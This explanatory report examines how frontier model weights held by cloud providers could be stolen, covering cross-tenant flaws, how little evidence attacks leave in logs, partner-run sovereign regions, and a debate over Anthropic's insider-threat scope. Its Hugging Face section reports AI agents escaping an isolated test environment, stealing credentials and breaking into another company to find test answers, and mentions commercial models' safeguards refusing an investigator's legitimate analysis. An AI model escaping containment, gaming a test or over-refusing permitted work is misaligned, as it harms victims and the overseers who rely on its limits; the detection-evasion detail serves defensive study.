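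*Rain* (2026), a paper by the Amsterdam security research group VUSec, shows that those defences weren't enough. The researchers combined L1TF with a second weakness that was harmless by itself, and called the result L1TF Reloaded. In a commercial cloud, they used it to obtain the private key of a web server running in another virtual machine. They report that this took 15 hours on average, on a server busy with other work and without detailed knowledge of the host or the victim's machine. They rented whole servers for the tests so that only their own data was at risk.

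The attack succeeded on Google Cloud, and Google paid the researchers $151,515, its highest cloud bounty so far. On AWS, they could read only harmless information about the host. Security Affairs' *$150K awarded for L1TF Reloaded exploit that bypasses cloud mitigations* attributes this to two extra protections there that restrict the memory the hypervisor can reach. CyberScoop reports that both companies have since patched their systems and that Amazon sponsored part of the research.

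A thief couldn't realistically copy a frontier model this way, because even at 1,000 bytes per second a two-terabyte model would take about 63 years. A key or password is a likelier target. L1TF affects only some older Intel processors, so the small, cheap machines where a developer keeps its credentials may need more protection from this attack than its accelerator servers do. Renting those machines on hosts that no other customer uses would remove the risk.

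The attack also leaves almost no evidence. According to the programme of WHY2025, a hacker camp where the team presented its work, the researchers didn't interact with the victim at all, so the victim's logs would have no entry. The provider would have a record that the attacker rented a virtual machine and kept its processor busy, as many honest customers do.

### The Entra actor tokens

The most far-reaching of the recent flaws was in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, where each organisation has its own tenant with its own users and administrators. In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could use a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in almost any other tenant.

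In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema traces this to "actor tokens", which Microsoft's services use when one of them contacts another on a user's behalf. Microsoft hadn't documented them. Anyone who held one could impersonate a user by attaching an unsigned note with that user's identity. Each token lasted 24 hours, nobody could cancel it, and the customer's login rules didn't apply to it. These properties were already dangerous within one organisation, but an older Microsoft interface called the Azure AD Graph extended the danger across organisations because it didn't properly check that the token came from the same tenant as the user.

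Mollema could have impersonated a Global Administrator, the most powerful role, in any tenant outside the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which he couldn't test. A Global Administrator can give themselves rights over everything the organisation keeps on Azure, which for an AI developer might include storage holding model weights. Mollema tried the individual steps in his own tenants and accessed nobody else's data.

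| Step | Entry in the victim's log |
|---|---|
| Obtaining an actor token | None |
| Naming a user in the victim's tenant | None |
| Reading lists of users, applications, security settings and disk-recovery keys | None |
| Creating accounts or changing permissions | Usually one, under a real administrator's name |

Even if Microsoft had logged when it issued the token, the entry would have been in the attacker's tenant. Reads left no entry because the Azure AD Graph didn't provide customers with logs of individual requests, except in a very limited preview of a logging feature. Its successor does provide them.

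To steal weights, an attacker would have needed the last step in the table to gain rights over the storage. That step would probably have left some evidence, but to a security team it would have looked like a change by one of its own administrators. Mollema noticed that these log entries combined the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft product such as Exchange, and he published a search that customers can use to find the combination. The search can't find an attacker who only read data.

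Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later, and in August it blocked another way to obtain the tokens. According to Mollema, Microsoft found no abuse in its internal telemetry, the records that its services send back to the company. He doesn't say what that telemetry contained or how far back it went.

### What a clean search is worth

For most of these flaws, the provider announced that it had found no evidence of exploitation. The more likely its search was to detect a real attack, the more reassuring this is.

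Let p be the chance, before anyone searched, that someone had exploited the flaw. Let d be the chance that an attack would have left a trace which the provider had kept and would recognise. If the search finds nothing, the chance that someone exploited the flaw anyway is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 5 percent, attackers exploit 500 of every 10,000 flaws of this kind. If d is 0.1, the searches catch 50 of those attacks and miss 450. The provider then reports no evidence in 9,950 cases, of which 450, or about 4.5 percent, involved a real attack, barely less than the original 5 percent. If d is 0.95, the searches miss only 25 attacks, and that share falls to about 0.3 percent.

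The same words from a provider can therefore mean very different things, and the difference grows over many flaws. A customer who had read twenty such announcements, all with d at 0.1, would face a chance of about 60 percent that at least one of the flaws had been exploited. With d at 0.95 the chance would be about 5 percent. (This assumes that the cases are independent, which may not hold if one capable group was looking for all of them.)

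The value of d is the chance that the attack left an entry, times the chance that the provider still had it, times the chance that the searchers recognised it. If each is 0.8, d is only about 0.5.

How long the provider keeps its logs can limit d more than anything else. Suppose a flaw existed for 18 months and an attack was equally likely on any day. A provider with 90 days of logs could find at most one attack in six, so a search that found nothing would reduce a 5 percent chance of an attack only to about 4.2 percent. With 400 days of logs, which is how long Google keeps its Admin Activity log, the figure would be about 1.3 percent, even if the search never missed an entry. After the Storm-0558 attack, Microsoft no longer had the logs it needed to explain how the hackers got its signing key.

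| Case | Provider's conclusion | Records searched | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB, 2021 | No customer data accessed | Not specified | Not specified |
| AppSync, 2022 | Only the researcher's own accounts involved | AWS's logs | To the launch of the service |
| Entra actor tokens, 2025 | No abuse detected | Internal telemetry | Not specified |
| CosmosEscape, 2026 | No unauthorised activity beyond the researchers' tests | Access logs | Not specified |

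AWS's statement about AppSync is the only one of the four from which an outsider could roughly estimate d, because it gives the period and the result of the search. The statement on CosmosEscape mentions "extensive reviews of access logs", but to judge it a customer would also need to know when the flaw first appeared and how far back the logs go.

The researchers had exploited the flaw themselves, so a search of this kind should find their activity if it works. AWS and Microsoft both said they had found only the researchers' activity, which suggests that an attack of that type did leave a trace. But this is a fairly easy test, because the provider knows who the researchers are and their activity is only days or weeks old. A spy might have used the flaw a year earlier and tried to look like a customer.

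The chance of detecting an attack, d, is probably close to zero for L1TF Reloaded, so finding no evidence of its use would tell us almost nothing about whether it had been used. For CosmosEscape, d may be quite high if the logs go back far enough. Legitimate requests for customers' primary keys should have come from Microsoft's gateway machines, so a request from anywhere else ought to stand out. An attacker who sent the requests from the gateway would be harder to find.

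The formula doesn't supply p, which depends on how long the flaw existed, how hard it was to find and how much an attacker stood to gain. Mollema, working alone, came across the Entra flaw while preparing a conference talk. State agencies employ large teams to look for such flaws, which is a reason not to set p very low for one that gave access to nearly every tenant.

### The Hugging Face reconstruction

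The records were much better in July 2026, when attackers did break into a shared service, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, says that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes customers' uploads. The attackers then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell from the pace and pattern of the activity that an AI system was carrying out the attack, but it didn't know whose.

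The intruder was a group of OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out. They broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred it might hold the answers to the test. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

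On 27 July Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 separate actions between the early morning of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. With that much detail, Hugging Face could identify the customer content the agents had opened, which amounted to five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The agents also read some operational records about search queries.

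This finding is more informative than a bare statement of no evidence because it includes the period, the number of actions and the sources. Hugging Face used its own logs from the affected machines and its API. While stopping the attack, it also retrieved some of the agents' logs from someone else's server, which the agents had taken over and worked from. Investigators could therefore match commands the agents had sent against entries in Hugging Face's logs.

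Few victims get that chance, because a careful thief keeps no log on a machine that others can reach. Comparing the two sets of records would also directly measure part of d, namely the share of the agents' known commands that also left an entry in the platform's own logs. A company with only its own logs cannot count the commands missing from them.

Other evidence survived in two public Hugging Face repositories, where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security vendor, lists 544 objects from the repositories, of which the vendor retrieved 510. The objects cover only about eight and a half hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours. No single organisation had the whole story either. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI named the product through which the agents had reached the internet, JFrog's Artifactory, which Hugging Face had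 only described.

The reconstruction is incomplete, though, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs. There may have been more actions than the 17,600 counted. Even if the logs that investigators reviewed show no bulk copying, data may still have left the company. Dubach calls such results "bounded findings" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and says that linking several of these alerts revealed the intrusion. It then had AI agents analyse the recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in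 the logs never had to leave them. Afterwards it changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response somewhat.

### Why cloud flaws often lack a public number

Flaws in ordinary software usually get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The catalogue exists mainly to tell administrators which products to update, so for many years it left out most flaws in cloud services, where the provider makes the repair and customers have nothing to install. ChaosDB never got a CVE number, but the container toolkit flaw did because cloud companies and other users had to install NVIDIA's fix.

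The practice makes sense for patching, but without numbers for these flaws, there is no standard place to look up how often a provider's barriers between tenants have failed. A developer choosing where to keep its weights has to rely on researchers' blogs and whatever the provider chooses to publish.

Cloud providers have begun to issue CVE numbers for flaws in their services even when customers don't need to act. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would do this for critical flaws, and Google Cloud announced a similar policy later that year. The Entra flaw became CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September 2025, with the maximum severity score of 10. Its record and that of another Entra flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-59246*, both have a tag for flaws that exist only in a hosted service. Providers still don't number every case. Wiz gives no CVE number for CosmosEscape, although it exposed every database in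 the service.

Even when a flaw has a CVE number, customers may learn little about it. The description in Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) only repeats the title. Microsoft's *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* adds that customers don't need to do anything. SecurityWeek argues that such a notice can create a false sense of security, because readers are unlikely to guess that the flaw had left nearly every tenant in the world open to attack. Customers learned that 13 days later from Mollema's article.

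The CVE record doesn't show when the flaw became exploitable or which logs Microsoft searched. A separate public list of cloud flaws has fields for the exposure period and known attacks, but both are blank in sapirxfed's entry on the Entra flaw.

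## Regions run by partners and governments

Cloud providers run most of their regions with their own employees. In other regions, a local company operates the provider's technology under licence, the provider works through a separate European company, or a government requires staff with security clearances. Whoever runs a region normally keeps its logs, so a developer whose weights are stored there may need records from a company it has never dealt with.

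### Why these regions exist

China requires foreign cloud companies to work through local firms that hold the necessary licences. In Europe the main worry is foreign legal demands, such as those under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction, wherever those companies store it. Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance*, a press release from a firm that moves customers to a German-run cloud, cites a 2026 survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 85 percent of companies thought Germany too dependent on American cloud providers.

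Providers market these regions as offering "digital sovereignty". Mustafa Isik, who leads AWS's technical work on the subject, divides it into two parts in Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a sponsored presentation. Data sovereignty covers where the data is and who can access it. Operational sovereignty covers whether the cloud keeps working through a disruption and whether customers can understand how it runs.

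Isik describes what customers want for their own data. A model developer has weights in the same region, and rules that keep foreigners out may also exclude the developer's security team.

### Who runs the region and keeps its logs

Azure in China is a physically separate copy of Azure. Microsoft explains that Shanghai Blue Cloud, a subsidiary of the Chinese data-centre company 21Vianet, operates it and signs the customer contracts. According to 21Vianet's *General Inquiries*, Microsoft supplies the technology under licence.

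It is less clear who keeps the record when someone opens customer data in Azure's Chinese region. Microsoft says 21Vianet promises independent audits, separation between customers, and privacy terms for its subcontractors. But in its security documentation for the region, Microsoft still describes its own support staff, who have no access by default and must request it for a particular case, and its policy of logging and auditing those requests. The passage may be left over from Azure's global documentation. A developer would have to ask whether the same rules bind 21Vianet's engineers and which company keeps the log.

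AWS has two Chinese regions, which the local companies Sinnet and NWCD operate. In its documentation for them, AWS repeats its claim that no "Amazon system or person" can log in to a Nitro host or read a virtual machine's memory. Read literally, the claim covers Amazon's employees but not those of Sinnet and NWCD. That may not matter for the hosts, because nobody should be able to log in to a host that has no login mechanism. It matters more for the administrative commands, which somebody still has to issue. The team that developed Nitro monitors the log of those commands, but AWS doesn't explain in that documentation whether the team receives entries from the Chinese hosts.

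European partner clouds follow a similar pattern. Bleu, a French company that Orange and Capgemini set up, offers Microsoft's services, and S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence group Thales, offers Google's. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs Microsoft technology in German data centres, under German law, with security-vetted German staff. That description of Delos comes from a press release by the migration firm, which is a business partner.

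AWS, by contrast, owns its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg in January 2026, through a separate corporate structure under German law. Fröhlich and Söldner, in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, name Kathrin Renz as head of the German operating company and Stéphane Israël as head of the whole offering. AWS designed the cloud to work independently of its other regions, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*. EU residents run it, and AWS is gradually moving towards a workforce of EU citizens.

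Unless a customer chooses otherwise, their files stay in the EU, along with the metadata they create, such as roles, permissions and settings. Amazon quotes an executive at the credit agency SCHUFA who describes the region as having "no access from outside Europe". AWS also announced a European security operations centre dedicated to the region. If the executive is right, AWS's security staff in Seattle can't look directly at activity in Brandenburg, although the European team can presumably warn them about a threat.

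Even usage records seem to stay inside the region. *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud in Germany for Data Control*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, describes billing and metering systems that operate entirely within it. A team outside the region that looked for thieves by their unusual spending would not have those figures.

AWS runs even stricter, classified regions for American agencies that handle secret information. These regions have no connection to the public internet, and their operators need security clearances. A log from such a region could be classified, because it may reveal which agency was doing what and when. If so, AWS's ordinary security staff couldn't read it unless they had clearance or someone authorised its release.

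| Region | Operators' employer | Who probably holds host logs and the keys to hosted weights | Central security team's view | Can logs leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure in China | 21Vianet | 21Vianet | Unclear | Unclear |
| AWS in China | Sinnet or NWCD | The local operator, perhaps AWS too | Unclear | Unclear |
| Delos | Delos | Delos | Probably only what Delos shares | Unclear |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's European companies | AWS's European companies | Apparently none from outside the EU | Customer metadata stays in the EU by default; host logs unclear |
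| AWS's classified regions | AWS, with cleared staff | AWS, under government rules | Cleared staff only | Probably only with official approval |

The third column assumes that the region's operator also runs the model service. Where an entry is "unclear", a developer can't plan an investigation that depends on the log, because the log may never leave the country.

### Whether the weights are in the region

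A model can be available in a region without its weights being there, because Amazon Bedrock can pass requests to another region in the same part of the world or to any commercial region. AWS's *Regional availability* lists 26 regions from which customers can call Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, but AWS doesn't offer processing within the region in any of them.

Routing lets a provider keep the weights in a few places and serve customers everywhere. But requests can't leave a sovereign region, so each new one needs another full copy of the weights.

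AWS offers Google's Gemma 4 in its Brandenburg region. 최 (2026), in *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공*, reported in September that AWS processes all requests to the model inside that region and doesn't offer global routing there. All three versions of Gemma 4 run on Mantle.

Stealing Gemma 4's weights would be pointless, though, because Google releases them under a free licence. In May Amazon also announced the addition of Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI to the region. Of these, only Nova 2 Lite has secret weights, and Amazon both developed and hosts it. The announcement didn't include Claude or OpenAI's closed models.

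The hardware may be one reason. The rented GPU servers that Amazon announced at the same time use Nvidia's L4, a small accelerator with 24 gigabytes of memory. Holding a two-terabyte model in memory would take at least 84 of them. Bedrock may run on other chips in Brandenburg, so this is only weak evidence about its capacity there.

Cloud regions in China are the least likely to hold American frontier weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have long left mainland China off their lists of supported countries, and a copy there would be under Chinese jurisdiction, on machines run by a Chinese company's staff.

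At least one of AWS's classified regions must hold Claude weights. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) that customers in its Secret - East region could use Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a Claude model for government customers, alongside two Amazon models. The region has no outside connection, so it can't send requests to a commercial data centre. AWS publishes few details and asks interested customers to contact it, so a newer Claude model may have replaced this one.

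AWS also has GovCloud, a pair of separate American regions for sensitive but mostly unclassified government work. To use a Bedrock model there, a customer first accepts its licence through a linked account in an ordinary region, then enables the model in GovCloud. The record of that agreement is therefore in the commercial cloud, although the customer uses the model in GovCloud.

### Claude in a customer's own building

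On 2 December 2026 AWS and Anthropic announced an arrangement that puts closed frontier weights outside any AWS data centre. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes how customers can run Claude through AWS AI Factories, which are sets of equipment that AWS installs in a customer's building. The customer provides space and power, and AWS supplies and operates the accelerators, storage and networks. A customer can use the equipment alone or share it with a group it trusts, such as the agencies of one government.

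The customer doesn't receive a downloadable model, as ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* stresses. But Amazon says the accelerators in the customer's building process the prompts and answers, so the weights must be on those machines. The available models include Claude Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable, and ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories, depending on the country. Akbank in Turkey and the legal software company Forlex in Brazil are among the organisations that want the service, while the Brazilian oil company Petrobras says it is still exploring it.

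AWS says it meets Anthropic's security requirements. It relies partly on Nitro v7, a new version of its server hardware that it says gives operators no access to the Trainium and Nvidia chips. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) cites TechCrunch as reporting that Nitro v7 is one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run in other companies' buildings.

AWS's promise of zero operator access covers its own staff, but AI Factories add a risk from the people who control the building. Until now, someone who wanted to probe a Claude server on Bedrock had to get into an AWS data centre. In an AI Factory, the customer's own guards decide who gets in, and the customer may want a copy of Claude that works without Anthropic's restrictions. NCC Group's review of Nitro excluded physical security, and the physical attacks of 2025 showed that an insider might need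 little equipment to attack some processors. Those attacks didn't target Nitro v7, so they don't show that it would fail.

An AI Factory may be better for monitoring than a partner-run region. AWS manages it to the same operational standards as its own regions, so AWS's central security team can probably still receive the host's logs. The customer would have the door records and camera footage, so a developer investigating a physical theft would need records from both AWS and the customer.

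KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026), a German commentary, questions whether the arrangement makes customers sovereign, because they still depend on AWS and Anthropic. That dependence is an advantage for Anthropic because AWS stays in charge of the machines that hold the weights.

### OpenAI's German offer, custodian by custodian

Delos is the clearest example of several companies being involved between a model's developer and the machines that run it. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for German governments, administrations and research institutions. OpenAI said the partners planned to launch it in 2026. Delos would run it on Microsoft's Azure.

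SAP (2025) planned to expand Delos's infrastructure to 4,000 GPUs for AI work. That suggests the models would run in Germany, since a service that forwarded requests elsewhere wouldn't need so many. If each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's H100, together they could hold up to 160 copies of a two-terabyte model. The partners' published plan is too general to show whether OpenAI would deliver its largest models or who would control the keys to them.

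If OpenAI did deliver a weight file to Germany, and someone offered a copy for sale six months later, OpenAI would have its own log of sending the file, but everything after that would be in other companies' records.

| Custodian | Likely role | Records it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | Owns Delos and leads the service | Users' activity in SAP's applications; security reports from Delos |
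| Delos | Runs the servers and storage | Reads of the weight file, key use, host logs, engineers' access |
| Microsoft | Supplies the platform software | Software updates, support tickets, any diagnostic files from Delos |
| Building's owner, if not Delos | Supplies the site | Entry records and camera footage |

That puts three or perhaps four companies between OpenAI and the machine. On Azure, there would be only Microsoft and possibly a landlord. The table is partly inferred from the companies' announced roles, since their contracts aren't public.

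After a theft, investigators would first check Delos's storage log. If it showed an unexplained read, OpenAI would want to know which engineer was working and why. If the log had no such entry, the thief might have used a faulty update or a crash dump that Delos had sent to Microsoft for analysis, and Microsoft would have the relevant records. Any of the companies could have a legitimate reason to refuse to share information. For example, SAP might need to protect a ministry's confidential work, and Delos might need to protect its employees' privacy.

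A rough calculation shows why extra custodians matter. If the investigation needed a record from each of n companies, and each would provide it in time with probability r, the chance of getting all of them is

rⁿ

If r is 0.8, the chance is 64 percent for two companies and about 41 percent for four. The companies' decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because one refusal might encourage another, and a contract that required disclosure could raise r for all of them.

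Microsoft's engineers could also have an indirect route into Delos's cloud. Microsoft says most platform work in the Azure regions it runs is automatic, but engineers occasionally need access for maintenance, for faults that monitoring finds, or for customers' support cases. Delos's engineers would face the same faults in software they didn't write. If they entered commands that Microsoft's specialists had suggested, the log would list the Delos employee as the person who entered them, as it would list a "digital escort" in Microsoft's government cloud.

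### Foreign demands

Critics of the German offer have focused on the law. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* points out that running the service on Azure raises sovereignty questions because of the CLOUD Act. The partners reply that it will meet strict standards for sovereignty and legal compliance.

If Delos's staff run the machines and control the keys, Microsoft may have nothing to hand over under an American order except its software and support files. OpenAI is also an American company, so such an order could cover any prompts it received for misuse checks. SAP is German, but it does business and lists shares in the United States, so a court might have to decide how far its obligations extend.

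American authorities can demand a model from OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, whether or not a copy is stored in Germany. A copy in Germany is also within reach of German courts and agencies, which Delos would have to answer to. The arrangement that protects a German ministry's documents from Washington therefore gives German authorities some legal power over an American company's model. OpenAI may consider that risk acceptable in Germany, but the same risk makes it harder to place weights in a country whose courts it doesn't trust.

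### How far separation limits a break-in

Providers and European authorities have a good security argument for isolating these regions, as well as a legal one. The CosmosEscape flaw was serious partly because one signing key worked for all tenants in every region. A cloud with its own keys and logins should contain such a break-in. Isolation also makes theft over the network harder, especially in a classified region.

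Separate clouds still run much of the same software. A flaw in Microsoft's code could exist in Azure, Delos and 21Vianet's region at once, and each operator has to install the patch. Attackers may read about the flaw before every operator has installed it.

Searching for past attacks is also more complicated. When Microsoft announces that it has found no abuse in its records, a customer of a partner-run cloud needs to know whether those records included the partner's. If they didn't, the customer learns almost nothing from the announcement. The partner would have to search its own records, with fewer specialists and without the attack patterns Microsoft had noticed elsewhere.

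Central monitoring is useful because a thief may try the same method in several places. An unusual login at 21Vianet might look harmless alone, but suspicious to someone who had seen the same IP address in Azure's Irish region an hour earlier. Separate operators can still exchange addresses or warnings if both companies agree and the law allows it.

European authorities have tried to find ways to check a cloud's independence. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, has published criteria for cloud autonomy under the name C3A. SAP (2026) assessed its own cloud, SAP Cloud Infrastructure, and says it meets all of the sovereignty requirements. In June, after an evaluation of about 12 months, the BSI authorised that cloud to process information with Germany's lowest classification. Only security-cleared staff operate it.

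That decision applies to SAP's own data centres and open-source platform. SAP sells Delos separately, and the BSI's authorisation for one doesn't cover the other. The decision also concerns the protection of official information, so an evaluator could approve every control over a ministry's documents without asking whether an American developer would learn that someone had copied its model.

Developers could ask for less than full central monitoring. An operator could keep the full access log for its weight files in the region and send the developer only the time, file and number of bytes for each read. Those three fields don't name employees, so they should be easier to send across a border than the whole log. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a similar approach to misuse data, which stays in storage that the customer controls.

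## Whether developers' security promises cover cloud staff

Developers make public promises about protecting their model weights even when other companies store them. In 2025, Anthropic made an unusually specific promise, listing the kinds of thieves it meant to stop. People then disputed whether the list includes the staff and executives of the cloud companies that hold its weights.

### The policy text of May 2025

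Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In 2025 the policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic first applied the third, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 that May. The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

The standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws.

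A footnote to "internal employees" divided insiders into "basic" ones, who have no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" ones, who have standing access to such systems or can request temporary access. The label depends on access, not skill, so a junior technician with the right login counts as sophisticated. Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated ones out of scope.

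That exclusion dates from 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained that its main worry at this level was large numbers of people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from an unguarded model. It thought this more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" able to steal a model didn't change the risk much.

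The standard also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria in a partner's environment with different safeguards. In its account of the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic required partners to have their own insider threat protections and access approval. It listed attacks on cloud providers among the methods thieves might use, but its examples of physical attacks were office break-ins and the coercion of employees, not tampering inside a data centre.

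### Habryka's argument

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He had sent Anthropic a version of the argument a month or two earlier. It runs as follows:

1. Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations that could have such teams.
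2. Claude is available in many cloud regions, so its weights are probably in many ordinary data centres belonging to those companies.
3. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could get the weights out of a running machine. Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing, which recommends protections that he thought most data centres lacked.
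5. Anthropic is therefore not protected against a group that it listed as in scope.

The argument depends on who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean people who work for Anthropic. On his reading, a Google engineer is an outsider, and sending weights to Google doesn't turn its executives into Anthropic's insiders. He also thought the cloud companies were not among the ten or so excluded groups, because a company that owns the machines doesn't need unknown flaws to get into them, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten.

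Habryka wanted to know whether Anthropic's policy could be taken literally, and he did not call the company reckless. He wrote that he had long thought its commitments unrealistically ambitious, and that he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. With less confidence, he suspected that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's, which would let in a wider range of thieves.

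### What "insider" means

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for any of the partners Habryka named, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Habryka reported that Clinton had also pointed, in a brief private response, to the 14 May update excluding sophisticated insiders.

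The two replies are compatible because Anthropic can apply the same standard at its partners' sites as at its own, and that standard does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders at either. But someone who read only the public reply might conclude that the standard protects Claude from Amazon's executives.

Habryka asked Clinton to confirm that none of the providers could extract the weights even with an executive's support. Clinton had said he didn't expect to answer follow-up questions there. Habryka accepted that publishing details of security measures can help attackers.

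Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because of the May update. He cited CISA's definition of insider threats to support counting partners' staff as insiders. He thought the category was natural because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons wherever they work. Their employer also has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

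Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought that most of the excluded people were inside Anthropic, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

They were counting different things. The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, which could include anyone who can log in to the host or open the rack. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the *weights*. He said that even after asking around, he wasn't sure why Anthropic had chosen the footnote's wording. The choice matters for three kinds of people:

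| Person | Insiders are Anthropic's staff only | Partners' staff count; any access to the systems excludes them | Partners' staff count; only authorised access to the weights excludes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with authorised access to the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud technician who can enter the data hall but has no right to the weights | Covered, if working for a group in scope | Excluded | Covered |
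| Cloud executive who orders a theft but has no right to the weights | Covered, as corporate espionage | Probably excluded | Covered |

Only the middle reading puts Habryka's case entirely outside the standard. He therefore argued that Karnofsky's clarification had brought the cloud executives, and so the alleged violation, back into scope. Karnofsky replied that Habryka had misdescribed some of what he meant. He guessed, without confidence, that people who could log in to the same machines but weren't authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to take them. He also pointed out that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

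Habryka eventually lowered his estimate to hundreds, or perhaps only tens, of people at other companies with both the opportunity and a motive. Neither man published a way to check any of these numbers. Anthropic and its partners could count the people concerned from their access lists, but outsiders can't.

Habryka's reading better fits the ordinary meaning of the words. The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and Anthropic's explanation of the May change also refers to employees. Habryka said the five to fifteen people he had consulted agreed with him, though he had chosen them himself, and he put the chance that a neutral judge would agree at about 75 percent. Karnofsky's reading makes more sense given the policy's purpose. If the main danger is a small terrorist group getting the model, a theft by Microsoft adds little to that danger. Karnofsky said he would push for the next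 version to be clearer.

Another participant raised a problem that arises however the standard is read. Criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. Such a criminal is an outsider, whom the standard covers, but looks to the computer like an insider, whom the standard excludes. To stop the criminal, Anthropic needs controls that would also slow down a dishonest employee. The same applies to a cloud engineer's account.

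### How likely such a theft is

Karnofsky said he knew of no reason to think that these companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team able to carry one out, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He gave no data or calculation for either figure.

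Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, thought the chance that Microsoft would steal model weights was close to zero. He argued that theft would be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that if Microsoft were caught, it would lose far more in market value than it had gained. Habryka replied that Volkswagen staff cheated on emissions tests even though the company had less to gain and a great deal to lose.

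He also sketched a case in which a theft might pay. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stolen weights made that 10 percent more likely. The expected gain, g, would be 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent of the company's value. If c is the chance of being caught and L is the loss in that event, the theft pays when

g > c × L

If c is 10 percent, the figure Habryka used as an upper limit, the theft is profitable as long as getting caught would cost less than 30 percent of the company's value. If c is 50 percent, a loss of 6 percent is enough to make it not worthwhile. If c is below 3 percent, even losing the whole company wouldn't outweigh the gain. This calculation leaves out prison, which falls on individuals and was central to Hodak's argument, and it assumes that the stolen weights are as useful as the executive hopes.

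Habryka and Hodak could agree about the gain and the penalty and still reach opposite conclusions, because they assumed different chances of being caught. Habryka thought Anthropic's position also rested on the assumption that a provider would run a very high risk of discovery if it carried out such a theft.

### Whether anyone would notice

The chance of being caught depends on who is behind the theft. An engineer acting alone has to get past the provider's logs and its security team, which has strong reasons to stop the theft. If the provider's leadership orders it, the company stealing the weights also controls those logs and that team.

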